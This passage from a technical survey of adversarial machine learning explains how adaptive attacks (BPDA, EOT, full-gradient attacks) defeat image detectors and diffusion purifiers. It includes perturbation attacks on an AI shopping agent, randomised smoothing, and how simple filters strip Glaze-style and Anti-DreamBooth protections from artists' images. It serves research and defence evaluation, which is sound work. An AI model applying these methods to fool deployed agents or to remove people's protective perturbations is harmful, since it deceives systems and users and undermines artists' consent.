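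Evading all three detectors increased the perturbation's average L2 norm only from 0.11 to 0.18, which is still an RMS change of less than one grey level. Feinman's detector missed 96% of the images made to evade Gong's and 92% of those made to evade Metzen's. Images made to evade Feinman's detector evaded the other two only about a fifth of the time.

Carlini and Wagner studied ten detectors in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) and found that properties researchers had thought intrinsic to adversarial images were not. Many of the detectors also missed adversarial images from attackers who didn't know which defence was in use. A trace may therefore be specific to the attack a researcher tested, such as FGSM, rather than common to all images that fool the classifier.

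### Responses to noise

The earlier measurements of persistence showed that adding noise tends to weaken an adversarial label, and Roth and colleagues used this effect to build a detector. It measures how much, on average, added noise narrows the gap between the predicted class's score and each other class's score. If any gap narrows too much, the detector rejects the image.

This test would detect nothing on a linear classifier, because zero-mean noise changes the scores by zero on average, however close the image is to the boundary. The test therefore depends on the network being nonlinear, as do the cases where noise restores the right label more than half the time.

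Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, explain why the test detects both main families of attack. The test measures how much the predicted class's lead over a rival class falls, on average, when noise is added. In an invented example, the lead of "helmet" on a clean image of a helmet falls from 12 points to 11. PGD keeps increasing the loss and produces abnormally high confidence, so a PGD image might have a lead of 60 that falls to 40. A Carlini-Wagner image lies very close to the boundary, so its lead of 0.5 might become a deficit of 6. These drops of 20 and 6.5 are both much larger than the clean image's drop of 1.

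The same analysis shows that an attacker should make the image's logits resemble those of a clean image from another class. Tramèr and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10 with a budget of eight grey levels. Their attack always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught only 17% of the resulting images, compared with the 71.4% that Roth and colleagues had reported for their attacks. When the attack also averaged over random noise during optimisation, the detection rate fell to zero. Roth and colleagues had tried averaging over noise with PGD's usual loss, but this was not enough to evade the detector because the classifier remained too confident about the images.

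### The noise-and-distance test

Yu and colleagues tried to detect adversarial images whether they lie just past a class boundary or deep inside the wrong class. They argue that random noise rarely changes a natural image's label, yet an attack can move the image into a wrong class in a few steps. An adversarial image near the boundary can also be moved into another class in a few steps, but noise easily changes its label. An attacker can push the image deeper to make it stable under noise, but it then lies unusually far from any other class.

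One detector adds noise to the incoming image and measures how much the predicted probabilities change. It also runs its own attack on the image and counts the gradient steps needed to change the label, once for a chosen class and once for any other class. It rejects the image if the probabilities change too much or either count is too high.

The test worked very well on ImageNet against attackers who didn't know about it. With a false-positive rate of 5% and a budget of about eight grey levels, it caught 97.6% of PGD attacks and 98.1% of Carlini-Wagner attacks, while feature squeezing caught 66.9% and 30.4%. Xu and colleagues found the opposite pattern for squeezing, which caught nearly every Carlini-Wagner image in their tests but missed many BIM ones. Their Carlini-Wagner attack made small perturbations, whereas Yu and colleagues used Carlini and Wagner's loss inside a fixed L-infinity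 budget and report that it pushed images much further past the decision boundary than PGD's loss did.

Yu and colleagues also built an adaptive attack that optimized the image both to get a wrong label and to pass each check. The table gives detection rates for the PGD version on ImageNet, with a perturbation budget of a tenth of the pixel range and a false-positive rate of 20% for each detector. The learning rate controls how far each step of the attack moves.

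| Learning rate | Noise check alone | Distance to a chosen class alone | All checks together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 58.5% | 20.5% | 49.4% |
| 0.03 | 13.2% | 64.9% | 49.0% |
| 0.1 | 6.6% | 72.4% | 61.2% |

As the attack got better at passing the noise check, it got worse at passing the distance check, which looks like the predicted conflict. The worst-case detection rate of 49% was much better than feature squeezing's, but still modest for a detector that rejected one clean image in five and took about five seconds per image. At a false-positive rate of 10%, the worst case fell to 26.4%.

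### Between shallow and deep

The two properties are compatible, since clean images have both. Suppose the boundary is flat, the noise check accepts images more than 3 units from it, and the distance check accepts images less than 10 units from it. Clean images between 3 and 10 units away pass both checks, but so does an attacked image 5 units away on the wrong side. The detector can only work if the two sides differ, for example because the wrong class occupies a region too narrow to contain a point that passes the noise check.

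Tramèr and colleagues looked for images between the extremes. They ran 100 steps of PGD to make a confident adversarial image, then searched along the straight line between it and the original. If an image on the line was stable under noise but too far from the boundary, they moved closer to the boundary, and if noise disturbed it, they moved away. If neither check passed, they started again with a new adversarial image. Within the budgets Yu and colleagues had allowed, the attack reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, and the detector caught none of the attacked images.

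The earlier tests appeared to conflict in large part because of the attack. Yu and colleagues had summed four objectives, and Tramèr and colleagues doubted that any optimiser could reduce them all at once. They also found that the published code for PGD didn't take the sign of the gradient, as PGD usually does. Without the sign, the step size depends on the size of the gradient, which can be 10⁻⁵ or smaller when the classifier is confident and close to 1 when two classes are almost tied. This weakened the attack when it used the cross-entropy loss.

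The detector used the same code to count steps, so its count partly measured confidence and was a poor substitute for distance. Tramèr and colleagues think the defence would probably have done better with the standard version of PGD, but they leave open how robust it would be. They defeated the detector as published, but did not prove that every test combining noise and distance must fail. Anyone who proposes such a test now has to show that no adversarial image is both deep enough to pass the noise test and shallow enough to pass the distance test.

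Some detectors lose only part of their protection under a stronger attack. Yin and colleagues trained a separate detector for each CIFAR-10 class on attacked images. Accuracy here is the share of attacked images that the system either rejects or labels correctly. At a false-positive rate of 5% and a budget of eight grey levels, a better attack by Tramèr and colleagues reduced the accuracy of one version from 55% to 37%, and of another from 30% to 11%. The better version still did less well than ordinary adversarial training, which needs no detector.

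### Why robust detection is nearly as hard as robust classification

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves a limit on how much easier detection can be than classification, even though a detector needn't know the right answer. A detector is robust at distance ε for an image if it accepts the clean image with the correct label and, for every altered version within ε, either gives that label or rejects the version. Any such detector can be used to build a classifier that never rejects and is robust at distance ε/2.

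The classifier runs the detector on the image and uses the label if the detector returns one. If the detector rejects the image, the classifier searches all images within ε/2 of it for one that the detector accepts, and uses that image's label.

Suppose ε is eight grey levels in the L-infinity norm and an attacker changes each pixel of a teapot image by up to four levels. The search looks within four levels of the attacked image for an image that the detector accepts. It always finds one, because the detector accepts the clean image, which is in that range. Any image it finds is within eight levels of the clean one, and the detector never accepts an image with a wrong label within that distance, so the answer must be "teapot". The argument works for any measure of distance that obeys the triangle inequality. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can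 correct half as many.

The search may be far too slow for a real network, so this is not a practical way to build a classifier. Tramèr uses it to judge whether a claim about a detector is plausible. The construction needs no additional training data, and he argues that data, more than computing power, seems to limit robust classifiers. If a detector implies a classifier far better than any known one, its designers have therefore either made a breakthrough they didn't mention or tested the detector against too weak an attack.

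He applied this check to 14 published detectors, and the results reported for 12 of them implied a classifier better than the state of the art. For a detector by Miller and colleagues, the implied accuracy on CIFAR-10 was at least 75% at an L2 distance of 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%. For feature squeezing, it was at least 67% on ImageNet at a distance of 0.5, compared with 54%. Such figures could arise without measurement error because most of the papers had tested only fixed attacks.

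Passing the check is not evidence that a detector works. Roth and colleagues' figures implied at least 66% accuracy against perturbations of four grey levels. Their detector passed because an adversarially trained classifier had already reached 79%, but the adaptive attack still reduced its detection rate to zero.

The theorem also holds in reverse. One can turn a classifier that is robust at ε/2 into a detector that is robust at ε by rejecting any image that has a differently labelled image within ε/2. This detector is also inefficient, and it may reject clean images on which the classifier wasn't robust. Results for defences with mathematical guarantees closely match the theorem's prediction. On CIFAR-10, one certified classifier guaranteed 39% accuracy at four grey levels, and a certified detector guaranteed 37% at eight.

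A detector may therefore handle perturbations twice as large as an equally good classifier can, and the theorem doesn't rule out an efficient detector. It also doesn't show that robust detection is impossible, since human vision suggests that robust classification is possible. It leaves open whether some method could use extra computing at the time of classification to increase robustness. It doesn't cover adversarial patches, which change a connected group of pixels by any amount, because the usual measure of a patch's size is not a proper distance. The theorem concerns the worst image within ε, so it doesn't limit how well a detector can catch a particular attack by someone unaware of the detector.

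## Removal when the attacker knows the preprocessing

Recovery rates are high in tests with unaware attackers because those attackers did not design their perturbations to survive preprocessing. An adaptive attacker targets the whole system *h*(*g*(*x′*)) and so makes changes that the preprocessing *g* keeps.

The two-input classifier *f*(*x*) = 3*x*₁ + 4*x*₂ − 5, starting from (3, 4), shows how knowing the filter helps an attacker. The filter in this example removes three-quarters of any change to the second input and affects nothing else. Without the filter, the shortest perturbation that reaches the decision boundary, *f* = 0, is (−2.4, −3.2), with a length of 4. With the filter, this perturbation lowers *f* only from 20 to 9.6, so the label does not change. An attacker who knows the filter can use the gradient of the filtered system, (3, 1), to find the perturbation (−6, −2), which does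 reach the boundary. Its length is 6.32, so the filter makes the perturbation 58% longer but does not prevent the attack.

Enlarging the original perturbation would also work, but its length would have to be 7.69. An attacker who knows the filter can change the perturbation's direction as well as its size.

### Approximating a missing gradient

Many filters round numbers. Rounding's output stays constant as the input rises and then jumps, so its slope is zero almost everywhere. Backpropagation multiplies the slopes of successive operations, so one zero makes the whole system's gradient zero. A gradient attack then stays at its starting point, which makes the system look robust.

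Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner introduced a way round this, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. The attack runs the real preprocessing when it computes the scores. When it computes the gradient, it replaces the preprocessing with a smooth function that behaves similarly. Most preprocessing leaves the image looking nearly the same, so the simplest replacement is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. The attacker then takes the gradient of the bare classifier at the preprocessed image:

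∇ₓ *h*(*g*(*x*)) ≈ ∇*h* at the point *g*(*x*).

Suppose the preprocessing rounds both toy inputs to the nearest multiple of 5. The starting point (3, 4) becomes (5, 5), where *f* = 30, and the true gradient through the rounding is zero. BPDA instead uses the gradient of *f*, which is (3, 4). A sign step of 1 leads to (2, 3), which rounds to (0, 5), where *f* = 15. A second step leads to (1, 2), which rounds to (0, 0), where *f* = −5 and the label is "helmet". This perturbation has length 2.83, less than the 4 needed without preprocessing, because the rounding enlarged the attacker's changes.

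Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) often needs more steps than an ordinary attack because its approximate gradient is slightly wrong at each step. The smooth function that replaces the preprocessing must be used only in the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues also used it in the forward pass, the attack failed completely against one defence and was many times less effective against another.

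### Averaging over random transformations

Random preprocessing causes a different difficulty. If the system crops each image at a random position, a gradient computed for one crop may be a poor guide to the next. Expectation over transformation (EOT) optimises the average result over all the random choices *t*. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients,

∇ 𝔼[*h*(*t*(*x*))] = 𝔼[∇*h*(*t*(*x*))],

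so the attacker draws several random transformations at each step and averages their gradients. The attacker has to know the distribution of the random choices, but not the particular values that the system will draw.

Suppose the gradient is (3, 4) for half of the crops and (3, −4) for the other half. A change to the second input that helps the attack on one half hurts it on the other. An attacker who follows the average gradient, (3, 0), changes only the first input, which helps on both halves.

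Athalye and colleagues attacked a defence by Xie and colleagues that resized each image at random and padded it with zeros to 331 by 331 pixels, which allows about 12,500 combinations of size and position. Xie and colleagues had tested attacks on a small fixed set of combinations, which left the classifier with 32.8% accuracy, and had called an attack over many more "computationally impossible". Expectation over transformation (EOT) needs only a sample of the combinations at each step. It lowered accuracy to zero while changing no pixel value by more than eight grey levels, even when an attack counted as successful only if the classifier got the image wrong in ten out of ten trials.

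### The transformations of Guo and colleagues

Guo and colleagues recommended total variation minimisation and image quilting partly because both methods are random and lack a usable gradient. They expected these properties to make an attack difficult even for someone who knew both the classifier and the preprocessing.

Quilting replaces each small patch of the image with a similar one from a database of a million 5-by-5-pixel patches of clean photographs. It seems especially hard to attack because the result contains no pixel that the attacker altered. But the attacked image still determines which clean patches the program selects, so an attacker can influence the result indirectly.

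Athalye and colleagues tested all five of the transformations on Inception-v3, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs and a randomly chosen target class for each.

| Transformation | Method of attack |
|---|---|
| Cropping and rescaling | EOT |
| Bit-depth reduction | BPDA with the identity function |
| JPEG compression | BPDA with the identity function |
| Total variation minimisation | BPDA and EOT |
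| Image quilting | BPDA and EOT |

They first reproduced the original result, in which the strongest transformations gave more than 60% accuracy at the smallest perturbation size Guo and colleagues considered. At the same size, their attack reduced accuracy under the strongest defence to 0% and made the classifier predict the attacker's chosen wrong class every time.

The attack's perturbation has a normalised L2 size of 0.01. Athalye and colleagues give the equivalent RMS change as 0.05 of the pixel range in their text but 0.005 in their summary of results. Only 0.005 is consistent with a normalised size of 0.01 on an ordinary photograph. This is a change of about 1.3 grey levels on a 0–255 scale, so the attack didn't need a conspicuous perturbation.

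They caution that quilting may be stronger against an attacker who lacks complete information about the exact process. They attacked each transformation separately and did not test every combination, but they cite evidence that combining weak defences usually adds little to the strongest of them.

### Signs of a weak attack

In the same project, Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a 2018 machine learning conference. Seven relied on what they call obfuscated gradients, which are gradients that the defence's design makes missing, incorrect, random, or too large or small to use. They defeated six of the seven completely and one partially. The other two defences both trained the classifier on attacked images, and the stronger one kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of eight grey levels.

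They list five results that suggest an attack has failed because of bad gradients:

- A single-step attack does better than an iterative one.
- An attack without access to the classifier's gradients does better than one with access.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial images where a gradient attack finds none.
- A larger budget doesn't raise the success rate.

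The third test works because an attacker with no limit on how much they can change an image can replace a photograph of a teapot with one of a helmet. An attack that fails without this limit must be faulty.

Athalye and colleagues warned that these signs might not identify every case, but many researchers began to treat their absence as proof of a sound test. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) studied defences that inject random noise into the network and concluded, in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, that the five signs are not a conclusive test. Researchers need a better attack when a defence shows any of the signs, and may need one even when it shows none.

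### Minimal attacks that plan for compression

A minimal-perturbation attack needs only a change of condition to become adaptive. Carlini and Wagner's objective penalises an image while the classifier still gets it right. An adaptive version applies the same penalty to the compressed image:

‖*δ*‖² + *c* · *m*(*g*(*x* + *δ*)).

An attacker who knows that the image will be JPEG-compressed looks for the smallest perturbation that works after compression. This perturbation is usually larger than the smallest one that works without compression, and more of it is in coarse patterns that JPEG preserves.

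The table compares three versions of the Carlini-Wagner attack in white-box tests against JPEG. The ordinary version ignores the compression. The second optimises through a smooth approximation of JPEG at one fixed quality. RCW, the full method, also searches for the quality setting the target system uses, and queries that system once per image.

| Attack | Success, quality 70 | Success, quality 80 | Success, quality 90 | Average distortion |
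|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | 6.1% | 10.9% | 22.1% | 0.0665 |
| With JPEG at one fixed quality | 13.1% | 66.4% | 11.5% | 0.0684 |
| RCW | 64.2% | 66.2% | 66.3% | 0.1210 |

RCW succeeds about two-thirds of the time at every quality, with 1.8 times the distortion of the ordinary attack. The distortion scores are not in grey levels, so only their ratio is informative. Each score is also an average over only some of the images, presumably those on which the attack succeeded. If so, the ordinary attack's average covers only a few images, and the increase for a given image may differ from 1.8 times.

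Planning for one compression quality helped most at quality 80, presumably the setting the attack had assumed. Success rose sixfold there, with almost no extra distortion. It only doubled at quality 70, and at quality 90, where compression is lighter, the same attack did worse than ordinary Carlini-Wagner. This makes sense if the attacked images lie just past the decision boundary of the system with compression at quality 80, because a different quality rounds the coefficients differently and can return the images to their original class. An adaptive minimal perturbation can therefore still fail under processing the attacker didn't plan for.

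An attacker can also prepare for a range of JPEG qualities without querying the system. Lin and colleagues tested this on an AI model that answers questions about text in photographs, using 126 images and a perturbation budget of eight grey levels. Their first set of attacks included perturbations optimised to survive JPEG compression at qualities from 60 to 95. Against this set, the model was 66.9% accurate when images were compressed at quality 20. Adding perturbations optimised for qualities from 10 to 95 lowered accuracy to 57.1%. At quality 50, which is much closer to the first range, accuracy was 47.9% against the first set and fell by less than one percentage point when the new perturbations were added.

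Heavy compression still raised accuracy in this test above the 22.8% measured without any defence. But some of its apparent advantage over lighter compression arose because the attacker had prepared for the wrong range of compression levels.

### Diffusion purification

Diffusion purification changes the image much more than JPEG does. A diffusion model is an image generator trained to remove noise. DiffPure, the best-known purifier of this type, adds random noise to the incoming image, uses the model to remove it in many small steps, and passes the result to the classifier.

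After the noise has been added, the image is

*x*ₜ = √*a* · *x* + √(1 − *a*) · *z*,

where *z* is Gaussian noise and *a* falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise level rises. If *a* = 0.9 and pixel values run from −1 to 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.32. A perturbation of eight grey levels is about 0.06 on this scale, so the noise is roughly five times as large. The model has to rebuild the fine detail from what it has learned about ordinary images, and is unlikely to rebuild the attacker's speckle.

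Adding more noise hides more of the perturbation but also more of the picture, so a purifier that adds too much might turn a teapot into a plausible jug. Broad changes are harder to hide than speckle, because the model can still recover the average brightness of a large area from many noisy pixels.

A purifier can restore the right answer without removing most of the perturbation. When Lin and colleagues applied low-frequency perturbations to product photos, DC-4, a fast diffusion purifier, left a median of 91% of the perturbation's energy in the photo. Yet with DC-4 in place, the shopping agent chose correctly on 87.5% of pages under a set of attacks that included these perturbations.

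Purification is also slow, and it can damage small details. DC-4 took about one second to purify a shop page, while the original 200-step version took 46 seconds. On photographs containing text, shrinking them to the 256 by 256 pixels that the diffusion model accepts reduced clean accuracy by 35.7 percentage points. Purifying overlapping tiles at full resolution reduced it by 4.0 points when the system took the most common answer from 20 purified copies.

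### Better gradients, lower accuracy

Diffusion purifiers are hard to attack in practice because the attacker has to backpropagate through every denoising step to get an exact gradient. Ordinary software stores the intermediate results of all the steps, which can exceed the memory of a graphics card.

DiffPure reported 70.64% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of eight grey levels, using the adjoint method to estimate the gradient with little memory. Minjong Lee and Dongwoo Kim re-examined such purifiers in 2023, and later researchers cite their work as evidence that stronger attacks lower the reported robustness. DiffBreak, another evaluation project, changed the attack and also changed the test to a majority vote over several purified copies.

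*Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill and Cai, 2026) computes the full gradient using gradient checkpointing, which saves only the image and the random noise at each purification step. When the attack works backwards through the steps, it recomputes them one at a time and discards each step's intermediate results before moving to the next. The graphics card's memory use stays constant however many steps the purifier takes, but the computing time roughly doubles.

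Against an attack using full gradients, DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 42.75%, about 28 points below the original figure. The test used 510 images, so chance would explain only a few points of that gap. On ImageNet, with a ResNet-50 classifier and perturbations limited to four grey levels, accuracy was 22%, compared with the 40.93% originally reported. That test used 100 images, so its margin of error is about eight points.

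Du and colleagues also compared full gradients with BPDA. The energy-based purifier in the table uses a network that assigns low "energy" to realistic images, and it moves each image towards lower energy in 1,500 noisy steps. Every attack averaged over 20 random purifications, and the final test averaged the classifier's output over 50.

| Purifier on CIFAR-10, budget of eight grey levels | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under BPDA | Accuracy under full gradients |
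|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 93.3% | 86.1% | 41.8% |
| Discrete diffusion model | 90.8% | 76.5% | 35.5% |
| Energy-based model | 84.5% | 49.8% | 6.1% |

BPDA, which had defeated JPEG and quilting, was thus a weak attack on these purifiers, probably because a long purification process responds to small changes in the image very differently from the identity function used to approximate it. An evaluation that uses a standard adaptive method can still greatly overstate robustness if the method's approximation doesn't suit the defence.

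Randomness can also make a defense look weaker than it is. Suppose an image receives the right label after 60% of purifications. An attack that stops at the first mistake will soon count that image as a success, although a majority vote over 50 purifications would be right about nine times in ten. An earlier attack, DiffAttack, was reported to reduce DiffPure's accuracy to 46.88%. When Du and colleagues ran DiffAttack themselves and checked its saved images with 50 fresh purifications each, accuracy was 61.57%. Some earlier results therefore understated the robustness of these systems, even though the attacks used weaker gradients.

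### Known and unknown randomness

An attacker who knows the purifier may still not know the random numbers it will use, and diffusion purifiers depend heavily on those numbers staying unknown. *PurSAMERE* cites tests by Liu and colleagues in which the attacker knew both the purifier and the exact random numbers. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack was 16.8% with one standard way of running the diffusion model and 4.98% with another, although clean accuracy was above 85% for both.

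A defender can legitimately keep fresh random numbers secret, so these figures don't describe the usual threat. But they suggest that much of a diffusion purifier's robustness comes from the attacker's inability to predict those numbers, so software that reuses a random seed could lose much of its protection.

The PurSAMERE purifier avoids this dependence because its random numbers are fixed and assumed to be known to the attacker. It searches near the incoming image for one that is more typical under a generative model. The search radius sets the strength of the purification.

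| Search radius | Clean accuracy | Accuracy, unaware attacker | Accuracy, adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91.2% | 87.9% | 48.2% |
| 2.5 | 88.5% | 86.7% | 63.4% |
| 3 | 85.7% | 84.2% | 69.1% |

Purifier settings that work better against an unaware attacker work worse against an adaptive one. A developer who tuned the purifier against an unaware attacker would choose a radius of 2, which is the least effective setting against an adaptive attacker.

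Even the figures for the adaptive attack may be too high. The attack used BPDA with the identity function, a type of approximation that performed poorly in tests by Du and colleagues. The approximation may suit PurSAMERE better because it is a different kind of purifier, but a full-gradient attack would be a more convincing test.

An attacker may also know only what kind of purifier a system uses. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) optimised perturbations through a public diffusion purifier and tested them on systems with other purifiers but the same classifier. The attacker had no access to those systems' gradients or outputs. With perturbations limited to four grey levels, the attack's success rate averaged 80.4% across purifiers based on filtering, compression and diffusion.

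Wang and colleagues argue that purifiers that try to preserve the same useful features tend to share weaknesses. A shared classifier can't fully explain this, since perturbations optimised through weak purifiers transferred poorly to strong diffusion purifiers. Still, an attacker who also had to guess the classifier would probably do worse. The result weakens the case for keeping the choice of purifier secret or switching between purifiers at random.

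### An adaptive test on web-shop pages

Lin and colleagues also attacked their shopping agent through each defence. The budget was again 64 grey levels on one product photo, and the attacker optimised the perturbation on the same page the agent would read. The attack used BPDA for JPEG and exact gradients for the diffusion purifiers. For random defences, it averaged over two noise draws at each step.

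| Defence | Pages | Accuracy, unaware attacker | Accuracy, adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 60 | 60 | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| Random noise, standard deviation of 16 grey levels | 60 | 39.6% | 12.1% |
| Diffusion with one fixed noise level | 60 | 85.0% | 50.8% |
| DC-4 | 60 | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| DC-4+ | 60 | 89.2% | 80.8% |
| SSNI | 20 | 45.0% | 30.0% |
| DiffCAP | 20 | 25.0% | 10.0% |

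SSNI and DiffCAP are diffusion purifiers that choose the amount of noise separately for each image. JPEG and random noise lost most of the little protection they had given. DC-4+ held up best. DC-4 adds strong noise to the parts of the page that the model attends to most and weaker noise elsewhere, and DC-4+ strengthens the noise in those other areas. DC-4+ lowered accuracy on clean pages by 5.3 points, compared with 3.0 for DC-4.

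DC-4+ may have done well because the extra noise hides the perturbation better, or because it makes the attack harder to optimise, in which case a longer attack might succeed. Lin and colleagues describe the adaptive figures for diffusion purifiers as upper bounds on the true accuracy. They tested two of the purifiers on 20 pages with triple the attack steps and an added restart. Accuracy fell from 95% to 80% with the fixed noise level and from 97.5% to 95% with DC-4. They didn't run this check on DC-4+.

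The starting figures in that check are far above the accuracy on all 60 pages, so the drop may be a different size in the full test. With 60 pages, the 95% interval for DC-4+ runs from 70.8% to 90.0%. DC-4+ is the most promising defence in the table, but it needs to be tested with a longer attack and more pages.

### Randomised smoothing

Every result so far depends on which attacks researchers tried. Athalye and colleagues point out that one successful attack defeats a defence, whereas its designer has to show that no attack can succeed. Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee of this kind for small perturbations. The standard version comes from *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), by Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter.

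The system makes many copies of the image, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, and returns the label that the classifier gives most often. Cao and Gong's vote over random points around an image works similarly but comes without this guarantee. Let *p*_A be a lower bound on the probability that a noisy copy receives the most common label, and *p*_B an upper bound on the probability of any other label. The vote then stays the same for every perturbation with an L2 norm below

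*R* = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(*p*_A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function Φ used earlier for noise at a flat boundary.

Suppose σ = 0.5 on the 0-to-1 pixel scale, *p*_A = 0.9 and *p*_B = 0.1. Then Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) = −1.28, so *R* = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64. No perturbation shorter than 0.64 can change the vote, even if the attacker knows the classifier, the noise level and the method.

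The formula gives the distance from an image to a flat boundary, which is the worst case. If 90% of the noisy copies of an image are labelled "teapot" and the boundary is flat, the image lies 1.28σ, or 0.64, from it. Moving the image straight to the boundary splits the vote evenly. Other classifiers with the same 90% share may have curved or irregular boundaries, but "teapot" keeps its majority in all of them after any shorter move.

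Smoothing leaves the perturbation in place and adds noise so much larger that the votes on the original and attacked images can't differ by much. The guarantee therefore holds whichever direction the attacker chooses, and it doesn't depend on hiding gradients.

A radius of 0.64 is small for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, where it equals an RMS change of about 0.42 grey levels. That would cover the average DeepFool perturbation found earlier for GoogLeNet, about 0.37 grey levels RMS for a typical photograph. Changing every value by one grey level gives an L2 norm of about 1.5, which is outside the radius. A guarantee against every perturbation of eight grey levels would need a radius of about 12.

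Adding more noise doesn't always increase the radius. With σ = 0.5, the noise has a standard deviation of about 127 grey levels, which hides much of the picture. The classifier needs training on noisy images, and its clean accuracy still tends to fall as the noise increases. If doubling σ to 1 reduced *p*_A from 0.9 to 0.7 and raised *p*_B to 0.3, the radius would shrink from 0.64 to 0.52.

The system also has to estimate the probabilities by running the classifier many times. If the allowed risk of overestimating *p*_A is 0.1% and all of 100 noisy copies receive the same label, the lower bound on *p*_A is only 0.933, which limits the radius to 0.75 with σ = 0.5. With 100,000 unanimous copies, the limit is about 1.9, so a thousand times as much computing increases the maximum radius only about two and a half times.

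The guarantee is that the label stays the same within the radius, even if that label is wrong. A smoothed classifier that labels a clean image of a teapot as a helmet may be guaranteed to repeat the mistake for every perturbation within the radius. The formula guarantees nothing for larger perturbations, so a defender again has to rely on testing with the strongest attacks available.

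## Protective perturbations that others try to remove

Some artists and photographers add adversarial perturbations to their own pictures before publishing them, to stop image generators from learning a style or a face. In this case, the person training the generator does the preprocessing, to try to remove the perturbation.

In style mimicry, a forger trains an existing image generator a little further (fine-tuning) on perhaps 20 of an artist's pictures, then uses it to make new ones in the same style. DreamBooth, a popular fine-tuning method, can teach a model a person's face from a handful of photographs. Glaze and Mist protect against style mimicry, and Anti-DreamBooth protects faces. Nightshade, from the team behind Glaze, is designed to damage models trained on the pictures without permission.

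### How the tools compute a perturbation

Stable Diffusion, the generator in most of these tests, doesn't work on pixels directly. An encoder compresses the picture into a shorter list of numbers, its latent representation, and a second network, the denoiser, learns to predict noise added to that list. Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, explain that Glaze and Mist attack the encoder. If *E* is the encoder and *t* is a picture in another style, a simple version of the problem is to minimise

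‖*E*(*x* + *δ*) − *E*(*t*)‖ while keeping ‖*δ*‖ ≤ ε.

A charcoal portrait then looks much the same to a person, but its latent representation resembles that of, say, an abstract painting.

Anti-DreamBooth attacks the denoiser, which is harder because the denoiser changes as it trains on the protected photographs. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fragile by Design*, describe a loop of three steps:

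1. Fine-tune a copy of a stand-in model on clean photographs.
2. Use PGD to alter the photographs that need protection, so that the copy predicts the noise badly.
3. Train the stand-in model itself on the altered photographs, as a forger would.

Chen and colleagues ran this loop 50 times with a budget of 0.05 and PGD steps of 0.005. The budget is about 13 grey levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1, or about 6 if they run from −1 to 1.

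These attacks have no decision boundary to stop at, so they use the whole perturbation budget. Suppose an encoder gave each picture a single style number, 10 for the charcoal portrait and 50 for abstract paintings, and the budget allowed a shift of 25. The attack would move the portrait to 35, because any extra shift should make the mimicry worse. If a filter then removed 60% of the shift, the portrait would end at 20. A classifier would have to assign it to one class, but a generator trained on it might produce a partly convincing forgery, and only a viewer can judge whether that forgery is good enough.

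The Glaze website describes the tool's changes as minimal, but users can set the strength of the protection, much like a perturbation budget. The University of Chicago's *UChicago Scientists Develop New Tool to Protect Artists from AI Mimicry* reports that artists are willing to tolerate large perturbations because losing their style would be so damaging.

### The order of moves

Hönig and colleagues argue that protections of this kind have an inherent weakness, and credit Evani Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, who made the same case about facial recognition in 2021. An artist has to publish the protected picture first, and can't change the copies other people download. Uploading a better-protected version doesn't remove the old one from internet archives either. A forger can wait, try several removal methods, including ones that didn't exist when the artist published, and keep whichever works.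 The perturbation therefore has to survive all of them. The designers of a protection tool can prepare for known filters, but against a method chosen later they are in the same position as an attacker who is unaware of the preprocessing.

Moving last doesn't guarantee that the remover will have a good method. If a perturbation destroyed the artist's style, nobody could recover it. But the artist wants people to see that style in the published picture, so the information has to be there for a good enough model to find. Permanent protection therefore looks unlikely, although we can't infer from this how soon removal will become easy.

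### Removing face protections

*Fragile by Design* tests whether simple methods can already remove protective perturbations. Chen and colleagues protected portraits with Anti-DreamBooth and three related tools, giving each tool the generator and prompt that the forger would use. They then cleaned the photographs by one of several methods and fine-tuned DreamBooth on the results. The simplest method applied a bilateral filter several times, then a guided filter. Both filters smooth flat areas while preserving edges, and both are available in OpenCV, a free image-processing library. Another method was DiffPure, the diffusion purifier.

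The table shows results for one person. Similarity measures how closely the faces in images generated from the "a photo" prompt match the real face. The other columns give the share of "DSLR portrait" images in which a program found no face. With unprotected photographs, similarity was 0.69 and the program found no face in 13% of the portraits.

| Protection | Similarity, no removal | Similarity, filters | Similarity, DiffPure | No face, no removal | No face, filters | No face, DiffPure |
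|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-DreamBooth | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 90% | 30% | 30% |
| SimAC | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 100% | 13% | 23% |
| DisDiff | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 87% | 17% | 23% |
| HF-ADB | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 13% | 10% | 17% |

The filters removed essentially all the protection of SimAC and DisDiff. Anti-DreamBooth kept some protection. Its similarity after filtering was still well below 0.69, so the claim that no tool stays effective is slightly too strong. Each figure comes from 30 generated images, so a gap like 13% versus 23% is only three images. Chen and colleagues report the same trend for other people and show it in detail for SimAC with a second person.

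HF-ADB puts stronger perturbations in the detailed parts of an image. Its noise often remained after purification, perhaps because filters that preserve edges also preserve the noise near them. But the noise barely protected the face even before purification.

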